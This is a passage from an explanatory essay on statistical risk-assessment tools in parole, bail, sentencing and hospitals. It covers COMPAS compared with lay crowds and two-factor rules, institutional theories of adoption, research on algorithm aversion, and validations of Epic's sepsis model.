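| Parole | 1 state (1955) | Most paroling authorities (2017) |
| Pretrial release | 12 jurisdictions (about 2000) | 11 whole states and 228 counties in other states (2022) |
| Sentencing | Virginia, the first state with a tool in its guidelines | 27 states, and at least one county in 6 more (2023) |

The pretrial count is hard to reconcile with the 2019 survey in which nearly two-thirds of jurisdictions used a tool, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties. A survey may mostly reach places with a pretrial office, which are the most likely to have a tool, and a count of known users will miss some users. Both sources indicate that tools had become common.

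The 27 states in the sentencing list are Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, New York, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Utah, Vermont, Virginia, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin. What counts as use varies widely. Colorado's entry applies only to sex offenders, and Iowa's highest court has only permitted judges to consider scores. For Hawaii and Illinois, Stevenson and Doleac rely on a document from the LSI-R's publisher, Multi-Health Systems, which had an interest in reporting many customers.

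Sentencing was also an unplanned use of the tools. *Punishing Risk* (2018) points out that their creators explicitly warned that they had not designed them to help decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, nevertheless endorsed actuarial tools in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions.

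### The coffee can

By the early 2000s, agencies could choose from many competing tools, each with its own manual and training course. In 2005, the Canadian researchers Daryl Kroner, Jeremy Mills and John Reddon asked whether the choice made any difference. They took four established tools: the LSI-R, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and a Canadian score based on criminal history. As Skeem and Monahan describe it, the researchers printed the items on strips of paper, shook them in a coffee can, and drew items at random to make four new tools. When tested on the records of Canadian offenders, the random tools predicted both violent and nonviolent offences after release as well as the originals did.

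A statistical analysis of the items suggested why. The four tools covered the same themes: criminal history, an irresponsible lifestyle, psychopathic traits and criminal attitudes, and drug or alcohol problems. A handful of items from any tool is likely to touch on most of these.

The algebra of plain sums leads to the same result. Suppose two tools each add up 20 standardised items, with no item in common, and every pair of items correlates at 0.2. The covariance of the two totals is 20 × 20 × 0.2, or 80, and the variance of each is 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2, or 96. The totals therefore correlate at 80/96, or about 0.83. If the items correlated at only 0.05, the totals would correlate at about 0.51, so the result depends on how strongly the items correlate.

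Researchers had spent decades selecting the items in the can, however, and each strip came with a rule for whether the answer raised or lowered risk. The study therefore fits Dawes's view that most of the skill lies in choosing the variables, and it is evidence against paying extra for a particular combination of them. With only four random tools and one group of offenders, the study could have missed a small advantage for one of the originals.

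Larger comparisons found similar results. Skeem and Monahan cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies that found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71 for nine tools and called them essentially "interchangeable". Campbell and colleagues found slightly more variation. They estimated correlations with violent reoffending of 0.22 to 0.32, and the VRAG did somewhat better than two of the other four common tools. They also cite a study by Mills and Kroner in which four tools usually agreed about an offender, but predicted much less accurately when they disagreed. An agency that bought several tools to get a second opinion would therefore get less help in the cases where it particularly wanted one.

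If many tools predict equally well, accuracy can't explain why an agency chose one, or why it would pay for a new one. Since the 1970s, sociologists and organisation theorists had been studying why organisations adopt practices with no proven advantage. Four of their theories are relevant to risk tools.

### Adopting a practice to look legitimate

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders believe a proper organisation has them. A school is expected to have certified teachers and a hospital a quality department, whether or not these help pupils or patients. Having them brings funding and public confidence, and shields managers from awkward questions. But structures chosen to satisfy outsiders may get in the way of the work, so organisations adopt them formally and carry on working much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this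 *decoupling*. Managers then have a reason to avoid close evaluation, which would expose the gap between the formal structure and the daily work.

Psychiatry offers a possible example. NHS England requires secure hospitals to complete a 20-item violence assessment, the HCR-20, for forensic patients every six months, even for those with no history of violence. Silva (2020), in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, reports that psychologists spend dozens of hours on a single assessment, that the results are too long to read, and that staff frequently update them after making the clinical decisions. This is an opinion piece by someone who worked at a high-security hospital, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

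Meyer and Rowan's theory would be in doubt if officials' decisions followed the scores closely and agencies regularly checked their tools and dropped the ones that failed. Decisions under the federal parole guidelines did follow the scores fairly closely. The grid turned each score into a range of months, and Hoffman describes it as clearly structuring the Commission's discretion. The theory fits better where a score is one page in a thick file and officials can ignore it without consequence.

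### Compulsion, imitation and professional training

In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three mechanisms to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. Under *coercive* pressure, an organisation adopts what a government or funder demands. Under *mimetic* pressure, managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems successful. *Normative* pressure comes from the professions, whose members attend similar courses, join the same associations and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

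Coercion is the easiest to document. The federal First Step Act and the NHS requirement are examples, and Skeem and Monahan describe another, a Virginia law on sexually violent predators that names the tool to use and sets the score a person must reach for the commitment process to continue. Officials under such a law must use the tool whether or not they trust it, so explaining its use means asking why the legislature required it.

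Tool developers influence the research as well as the practice, since they publish many of the evaluations, write the manuals and train the staff. Silva complains that researchers who publish on the HCR-20 rarely disclose the fees they earn from training people to use it. The American Law Institute's endorsement also gave states a respectable model to copy, including for uses that the toolmakers had warned against.

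Copying is harder to prove, because organisations would also become alike if they all discovered the best option. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of American civil service reform shows one way to tell these explanations apart. Local conditions helped predict which cities adopted the reform early, but they no longer predicted adoption once the reform was widely accepted. The same pattern among counties adopting risk tools would support the copying explanation. Evidence that late adopters had tested the alternatives on local records and chosen accordingly would count against it. Copying can be sensible when nine tools predict about equally well, because a county that chooses the one its neighbours use can share their training and compare results.

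### Collecting information as a signal

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect information and then ignore it, ask for more when they haven't used what they have, and gather some of it after making the decision. They attributed this partly to incentives. The people who request information often don't have to produce it, and a manager who lacked a relevant fact looks worse afterwards than one who had a useless one. They also proposed that, because modern societies value reasoned choice, asking for evidence signals that a decision-maker is competent and careful, even if the evidence changes nothing.

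An organisation that only wanted to look legitimate, as in Meyer and Rowan's theory, could stop once it had an approved tool. In Feldman and March's theory, signalling gives each official a reason to request one more report, which would help explain why tools with dozens of questions survive when short ones predict as well. Their theory would also predict the HCR-20 updates written after the decision.

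Signalling would be a weak explanation if officials consulted scores as often in private decisions that nobody would review as in open hearings. Evidence that agencies shorten their questionnaires when research shows that the extra items add nothing would also weaken it. The theory is easy to overuse, because a judge who asks for a score and then departs from it may have weighed it honestly against a police affidavit, and the outcome of one case doesn't show whether the request was only a gesture.

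### Rules as a defence for distrusted officials

The best-known account of why numbers appeal to public bodies is the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter used the term *mechanical objectivity* for authority that comes from following fixed rules instead of personal judgement. He argued that officials turn to such rules when outsiders no longer trust their discretion, and that experts whose position is secure seldom want them. Victorian actuaries, for example, told Parliament that their work required the judgement of experienced gentlemen and could not be reduced to a formula. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, developed strict rules for weighing costs against benefits under pressure from railways, power companies and rival agencies that challenged its projects.

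The history of parole fits Porter's theory well. Illinois commissioned Burgess's work after a scandal over the sale of paroles, and the federal Board adopted its score while critics were attacking its unexplained decisions. Unlike accuracy, the theory also explains why the clinical professions preferred tools that left them in charge. The VRAG's developers wanted to replace clinical judgement altogether. The HCR-20's manual instead has clinicians score each item 0, 1 or 2 but advises against simply adding up the scores, because a single factor may justify a high-risk rating. According to Silva, the HCR-20 became the most widely used violence assessment in the world.

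Porter's account would be weaker if judges with secure appointments adopted risk tools as eagerly as elected judges who face angry voters, or if adoption were unrelated to earlier attacks on an institution. Virginia's tool fits the account awkwardly because it came from a legislature that wanted to save prison space, not from judges seeking a rule to protect themselves. The lawmakers may have been the ones who distrusted judges and wanted to restrain them. Porter's account can accommodate that, but it then becomes a theory of who imposes rules on whom.

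Most modern tools also fall short of strict mechanical objectivity. *The Future of Parole in America* notes that parole guidelines are only advisory, and that boards too often depart from them because they think a prisoner hasn't served enough time as punishment. The guidelines therefore restrain boards much less than a fixed rule would, although boards can still cite a number when it supports their decision.

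### Scores inside the courtroom

These theories predict different things about the people who receive the scores. Angèle Christin studied such people for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), through fieldwork in American criminal courts and in online newsrooms, where software showed journalists how many people were reading each article. In both settings, managers had promised that the numbers would guide decisions, but staff found ways to limit their effect, which Christin grouped into foot-dragging, gaming the numbers and open criticism.

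Esthappan reports from this research that judges in one Southern county saw the scores as supervision and a threat to their professional skill, and effectively ignored them. Court officers elsewhere adjusted the answers they entered until a tool gave the result they thought right. An adjusted score is misleading because it looks like independent support for the officer's opinion. If researchers later find that decisions agree with the scores, they may only be measuring how well the officers anticipated the decisions.

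The newsroom comparison helps to rule out the explanation that judges ignored scores only because the law prizes independence, since journalists behaved similarly. Both groups had an established craft and didn't want software to oversee it. Fieldwork of this kind can show what people do with a number, but not how often they do it or what they would have decided without it.

In surveys, judges appear more willing to use the tools. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. The second figure is higher, so some judges seem to decide in line with recommendations while doubting the scores behind them. The survey relies on judges' own accounts and can't show whether they would have decided the same way without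 the tool. In Virginia, researchers compared sentences before and after adoption and found that they became more closely related to predicted risk.

Decoupling is thus real but partial. The courtroom evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that numbers impress everyone, since the judges in Christin's study knew the scores had official approval and still ignored them. If scores look objective, that appearance may mainly influence people outside the courtroom.

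### When people prefer a formula's advice

Psychologists have tested the appeal of algorithms more directly by changing the label on a piece of advice. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's position in the charts. Participants then saw a number labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who first said 60, saw 80 and changed to 70 had moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Lay participants generally moved further when they thought identical advice came from an algorithm, a tendency the researchers called *algorithm appreciation*.

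The effect was smaller when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They resemble Christin's judges in this respect, although answering forecasting questions in an online study is very different from deciding whether to jail someone.

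Four years earlier, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found what looked like the opposite. Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost less confidence in a person after seeing that person make larger mistakes.

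The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's errors, while Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had just seen a model make errors. Many of Dietvorst's participants who had not watched the model were willing to rely on it. In 2019, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, and that describing a task in more objective terms increased their trust.

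Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list further causes of aversion, including a desire for control, moral discomfort and a belief that experts know things a formula can't. They say it is still unclear whether explaining how an algorithm works makes people readier to use it, and how well answers to hypothetical questions predict real behaviour. They point out that researchers use "aversion" for different situations. Rejecting an algorithm is plainly a mistake when it predicts better than the human, but may not be when nobody has compared the two. A judge who disregards a tool with an AUC of 0.58 may be protecting professional pride, or may have learned from experience that it adds little to what is in the case file.

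A tool may be popular with sponsors and unpopular with users partly because users see more of its errors. Legislators and foundation staff know a tool through its validation report and rarely encounter the individual cases it got wrong. A judge hears about the released defendant who is arrested again, but selective labels hide the opposite error, the detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. This explanation is inferred from laboratory experiments that did not include legislators or foundation staff, but it would account for the combination of official adoption and everyday neglect that Christin observed.

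In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who knew a model's average error were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. Almost every risk tool in the courts allows a much larger adjustment, because judges can override it. This makes a tool easier to accept, and it also means that a court can keep the tool for years without anyone having to follow it.

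## COMPAS against lay people and a two-factor rule, 2016–2020

In 2016, ProPublica published data that let outsiders test COMPAS scores, two months before Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Its journalists had obtained scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputed this. The argument about race drew most of the attention, but researchers could also use the data to test whether COMPAS predicted any better than a simpler method.

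According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff using COMPAS ask a defendant 137 questions after arrest, such as whether a parent has ever been to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into two scores from 1 to 10, one for any new offence and one for a violent offence. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has been used to assess more than a million offenders since 1998.

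Julia Dressel, a computer science student at Dartmouth, compared COMPAS with lay people for her undergraduate thesis, working with Dartmouth professor Hany Farid. She explains in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that everyone seemed to assume such tools predicted better than humans, but she and Farid could find no research proving it.

### Twenty guesses per defendant

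For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the Broward data. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each short descriptions of 50 defendants. Each description gave the defendant's age and sex, the current charge and its seriousness, and counts of adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Participants answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they saw whether it was right and their accuracy so far. They earned $1, and another $5 if they got more than 65% right.

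Bansak (2018) reanalysed the participants' answers in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with an average of 62%. Because 20 people had judged each defendant, Dressel and Farid could also take a majority vote, which was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. With 1,000 defendants, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the crowd and COMPAS were effectively tied. A second group of participants also learned each defendant's race, which made almost no difference to the accuracy of their votes.

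About 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 52% of the time. That baseline makes 480 errors and COMPAS makes 348, a reduction of 27%. The parole tables of the 1930s and 1940s typically reduced errors by about 16%. COMPAS scores therefore contained information about who would reoffend, but so did the votes of people with no training.

The crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of defendants, according to Dartmouth College. That figure and the two accuracies are enough to work out how often each was right when the other was wrong.

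| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 | 670 |
| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 | 330 |
| Total | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

When COMPAS and the crowd agreed, they were right 73% of the time. When they disagreed, the crowd was right in 163 cases and COMPAS in 145, a nearly even split. Replacing COMPAS with the crowd would have changed the prediction for nearly a third of defendants but left overall accuracy about the same.

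Dressel concluded that courts should question whether to use such tools at all. Newspapers mostly reported that the software did no better than random people, without mentioning that the people's 67% accuracy came from the votes of groups of 20.

### What the crowd had that a judge lacks

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and six colleagues published *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* in the September 2018 issue of *Federal Probation*. Four of the eight worked at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The eight state that none of them had ties to COMPAS, although several had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools. They complain that Dressel and Farid ignored decades of studies, from Burgess and Meehl onwards, in which formulas beat experts.

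The title of their reply describes COMPAS as more accurate than humans and as good as a group of 20. They point out that COMPAS beat the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin, which Dressel and Farid had played down. This matters because a judge sets bail alone, so the average individual's accuracy of 62% is a fairer stand-in for one person's judgement than the 67% reached by group vote.

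Pooling the participants' answers raised accuracy by only five points. If 20 people were each right 62% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. Participants must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they all read the same few facts and those facts are little help in judging some defendants.

Holsinger and colleagues object more strongly to the descriptions, which contained almost nothing but good predictors of arrest. A judge or probation officer has to find those facts among victim statements, family circumstances, employment, health and much else, some of it irrelevant or prejudicial. Earlier research had found that people predict more accurately when given a checklist of relevant factors. On this view, Dressel and Farid's participants already had part of what a risk tool provides, a selection of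 the relevant facts.

In the rejoinder, Holsinger and colleagues also argued that the feedback trained participants. Each participant saw 50 results in a row, which is more information about outcomes than many judges get in years, and Holsinger and colleagues expected people without this feedback to do much worse. They also suspected that advertising the task as "Predicting Crime" attracted people with some knowledge of criminal justice, and that the $5 bonus tempted some to look up the best predictors online. That last suspicion doesn't help COMPAS much, because a court has less reason to pay for a commercial tool if an amateur can match it after a few minutes with a search engine.

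Bansak raised a different problem, that courts often want a probability rather than a yes or no. He treated the share of participants who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of a defendant's risk, so 15 yes votes out of 20 meant 75%. Too many of these estimates were near 0% or 100%. He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The crowd scored 0.240, and two statistical models fitted to the same facts did significantly better. Giving every defendant the same 48% risk would score about 0.250, only slightly worse than the crowd's vote shares read literally as probabilities.

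That makes the crowd a poor source of probabilities, though Dressel and Farid had never presented the vote shares as probabilities. Bansak compared the crowd with his own models and did not test whether COMPAS gave better probabilities. He says that his results neither support nor refute the criticisms of COMPAS itself.

### When people fell behind

Repeating the experiment with changes to the feedback and the selection of facts could settle the arguments about them. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) did this in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, with 645 participants who each made 50 predictions. Two of the four researchers, Jongbin Jung and Sharad Goel, had also worked on the two-factor bail rule.

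Participants now chose a probability from a 30-point scale, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a yes. Half the design was about feedback, which the researchers gave to some participants at random and withheld from others. They also used four sets of cases:

- **Any new arrest, with COMPAS:** the same 1,000 Broward defendants, with a base rate of 48%.
- **A violent arrest, with COMPAS:** the same defendants, with a base rate of 11%.
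- **Any new arrest, with the LSI-R:** 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, with a base rate of 29%.
- **A return to custody, with the LSI-R:** 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, with a base rate of 9%.

The table gives each method's accuracy on the two Broward sets. Lin and colleagues fitted the regression to 6,214 other Broward defendants, using the same facts that participants saw.

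| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Dressel and Farid's result held on the original task, where people with feedback scored 64% and COMPAS 65%. Without feedback, people scored only two points lower, so feedback can't be the main reason lay people did so well in 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the 2018 result a likely artefact of immediate feedback, but that explanation fits the violent-arrest results much better than those on the original task.

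For violent arrests, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They were right 60% of the time, which means they made 400 errors in every 1,000 predictions. Only 110 of the 1,000 defendants had a violent arrest, so at most 110 of the errors could be missed arrests. At least 290 must be false alarms, more than twice the number of defendants arrested for violence. Participants made these errors even though the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate, a pattern psychologists call *base rate neglect*. It does little damage when about half of all cases have the outcome, because people who answer yes about half the time then predict the outcome about as often as it occurs.

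Feedback raised accuracy on violent arrests from 60% to 83%, mainly because participants learned to predict an arrest less often. The 83% figure favors the participants because it counts only the last ten of each person's 50 answers, after most of the learning had taken place. Even on those ten, they were less accurate than someone who always predicts no violent arrest.

COMPAS's 89% is about the score you would get by predicting violence for no one. The column therefore shows that people overpredicted violence, but not that COMPAS could pick out the violent defendants. Lin and colleagues recognised this, so they measured how well participants who had received no feedback ranked people by risk. These participants did worse than the existing tools on all four datasets.

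### What people do with more information

The two LSI-R sets made it possible to test whether more information improved the rankings. Some participants saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests. Others saw age and sex with a sentence on each of ten further factors, such as criminal history, work and drinking. The longer descriptions barely changed how well people ranked the cases, but the regression ranked them better with the extra facts.

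To show what this could mean in practice, Lin and colleagues supposed that an agency could supervise only the riskier half of its cases, and calculated what share of the people who later failed would be in that half. A randomly chosen half would include 50% of them. The figures below are for predictions that used the longer descriptions.

| | New arrest, base rate 29% | Return to custody, base rate 9% |
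|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Regression | 66% | 80% |

Roughly 175 of the people on probation returned to custody. The half of the group rated riskier would include about 100 of them if lay people did the rating, 130 if the LSI-R did and 140 if the regression did. The difference is substantial for an agency with limited staff. In the 29% set, the LSI-R's lead over lay people was only five points, and the sample was small.

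These results are the best evidence in this group of studies that a longer questionnaire can improve predictions. People and regressions ranked cases about equally well when given only a few strong facts, but only the regression improved when given more. The extra facts were all relevant to risk because they came from the LSI-R. Real case files also contain distractions, and Lin and colleagues suggest that these would make unaided people do even worse. They did not test this, and their participants were lay people, not judges.

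They also propose a cheap way to help judges. A court could ask judges to write down a risk estimate for each defendant and later tell them what happened. Judges seldom find out now, and the experiment suggests that they would learn to stop overpredicting. Learning to tell risky defendants from safe ones would probably be harder.

The claim that COMPAS merely matches untrained people therefore depends on the test conditions. It holds when about half of the defendants reoffend and people see a short list of relevant facts, but not when the outcome is rare and people get no feedback on their predictions, as in many real decisions. The unqualified claim still appears in the 2023 article *Psychological AI*, which states that COMPAS, its example of a black box, cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers.

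### Two factors against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid had also tested COMPAS against a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. The formula multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and predicts reoffending if the total is high enough. Dressel and Farid describe it as "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS with its 137 features. A data science blog post, *Recidivism*, reports that the two-factor formula was 66.6% accurate and COMPAS 65.4%. The post also tests a single-factor rule, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than two prior offences. That rule was 65.7% accurate on cases not used to build it. A blog post is weak evidence, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

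Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, disputed that its risk score used 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to the journal that published the study, the company states that the score has only six inputs. It says most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found from the company's documentation that the COMPAS score for general reoffending combines the person's current age, their age at first arrest and three subscales. The subscales cover criminal involvement (4 questions), work and education (12), and drug or alcohol use (10). That makes five inputs by their count, close to the company's six, but staff must collect 26 answers and two ages to calculate them.

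The correction makes the tie with the two-factor rule less surprising, since the COMPAS formula is much smaller than its questionnaire suggests. The tie is still awkward for the company, because if most of the questions have no effect on the risk score, a court that wants only the score gains nothing from asking them. Holsinger and colleagues defend long assessments mainly as a way to help plan treatment.

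equivant also suggested that the researchers had probably developed and tested their two-factor rule on the same data. This can lead to *overfitting*, the fitting of weights to chance patterns that hurt regression in Dawes's grades data. The risk is slight for a formula with two weights and several thousand records, and the algebra of unit weighting shows how little the exact weights usually matter. Lin and colleagues' regression also scored 68% on defendants whose records they had not used to fit it, although it included sex and the current charge as well as age and past arrests.

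A fairer complaint is that the comparison favored the simple formulas. Researchers fitted them to people from Broward County and tested them on other people from the same county and the same two years. COMPAS was years older than the data and had to work in many places. A county without good records could not be sure that a formula fitted in Florida would work as well locally.

The company argued that the tie confirmed COMPAS was sound, because pooling many people's guesses is a powerful method. It also said that COMPAS had again reached an AUC of 0.70, which it called an increasingly accepted standard for well-designed tools. The crowd's AUC was 0.71. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise reviews of court tools that give similar figures.

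| Review | What it covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nine tools, 68 studies, 13 countries | On average 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violence, 0.74 for sexual offences |
| 2021 | Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| 2022 | Nine tools used at sentencing | 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people |

COMPAS is therefore a fairly typical court tool, and the combined votes of 20 lay people who read a one-paragraph description of each defendant would rank among the better ones. The very low and very high values in the 2022 review come from small studies, where chance has more influence. A value of 0.42 means a tool ranked people slightly worse than guessing would.

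None of the replies overturned the result for the two-factor rule. The company disputed the number of inputs and the testing procedure but offered no comparison in which COMPAS performed better. Holsinger and colleagues dismiss differences of 0.02 in AUC as minutiae, and write that agencies now choose between tools by cost, training, accuracy and compatibility with their computer systems. Few tools would cost less or require less training than a two-factor rule. However, the evidence comes from one county, and the outcome measured is arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

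### Rules short enough to memorise

Other researchers set out to build simple rules that a court could actually use. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, the final version of the 2017 bail study, set out a three-step method that they call "select, regress and round":

1. **Select** a few features that predict the outcome.
2. **Regress** the outcome on those features to find a weight for each.
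3. **Round** the weights to small whole numbers. If the largest weight is to be 3, multiply every weight by 3, divide by the size of the largest, and round.

An automatic search through the 64 features in the bail data first produced a rule that used five: age, past missed court dates, type of charge, unstable housing and type of defence lawyer. The researchers thought some of these were unsuitable. Adding points for unstable housing, for example, may improve the forecast, but it would also keep more poor people in jail. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates.

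They then fitted a regression to released defendants, whose outcomes they could see. To follow the rounding step, suppose the regression gave a weight of 1.5 for two or more missed dates and 1.0 for one. The first becomes 3, and the second becomes 3 × 1.0 / 1.5, or 2. The finished rule has these points:

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
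| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The court releases anyone who scores below 3.5. A 28-year-old who has missed one court date gets 2 points for age and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 4, and has to post bail. At 31, the same person gets only 1 point for age, for a total of 3, and is released. About 20% of released defendants with a score of 3 missed a court date.

Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 79% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, and that the share who miss court would fall slightly, from 13.3% to 13.0%. The cut-off is stricter than in the 2017 version, which released 84%. The estimate again relies on guessing what detained defendants would have done if released, but one check is reassuring. Some judges had made the same decision as the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, so the researchers could mostly use actual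 outcomes for those judges. The estimated rate of missed court dates was again between 12% and 14%.

They also tried the method on 21 public datasets from other fields, for tasks such as judging credit applications and detecting heart disease. Rules with at most five features had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as a regression with every feature. Random forests reached 0.92. Complex models can therefore predict better than simple rules in some fields, even though the random forest did almost no better on the bail data.

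Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and her collaborators prefer rule lists, which replace points with a short series of if-then statements. In 2017, Elaine Angelino, Rudin and others built one from the Broward data. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin and colleagues report that such models, based on age and counts of past crimes, have matched black-box machine learning on several datasets, and that a judge could memorise one.

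The researchers think the larger benefit of a simple rule is that people can check it. Staff enter COMPAS answers by hand, so typing errors are likely, and the researchers found many Broward defendants with long criminal records and low scores. They could not tell whether these scores were mistakes because the COMPAS formula is secret. A defendant wrongly scored under the rule list would only need to show their correct age or number of offences.

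Secrecy also makes the company's description of the score hard to verify. According to the documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age, so the lowest raw score at each age should fall by the same amount every year. Rudin and colleagues found that it fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could confirm. ProPublica's statistical test for racial bias had also assumed a straight line, so an error in the documentation could have misled the reporters too. By ProPublica's measure, a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS.

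Rudin and colleagues argue that the public gains little from keeping the COMPAS formula secret, because academics have already produced equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. A vendor can argue that nobody would pay to develop such tools without being able to keep the formula private, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the years of work behind COMPAS would normally justify protecting it. Courts continued to use the complicated models despite the simpler alternatives.

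## The same test in hospitals, schools and city inspections, 2018–2026

Hospitals can test a risk tool much faster than courts can. Researchers waited two years to learn which Broward County defendants faced new charges, but ward staff know within a day or two whether a patient has got worse. Hospitals also see outcomes for patients across the full range of scores, so selective labels are less of a problem, although treatment can prevent the outcome a tool predicted.

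### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis. Epic sells electronic records software to hospitals and had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The model was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 and updated the score every 15 minutes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

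In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a study that tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model raised an alert in 6,971, or 18%, but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

The Michigan researchers also compared the model with the hospital's own doctors. Most of the septic patients it flagged got antibiotics on time anyway. It flagged only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not treated them promptly, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

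Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before turning the model on. If tuning means changing the alert threshold, the model can catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, and its AUC stays the same. Refitting the model to a hospital's own patients could raise the AUC, and Epic later added that option in a new version.

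Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from the choice of predictors. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they kept only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. This suggests that the model could add little to what doctors already knew. Other hospitals got better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

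Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled 22 outside validations of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The studies covered 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

| Epic tool | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care or death) | 0.79 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 |
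| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

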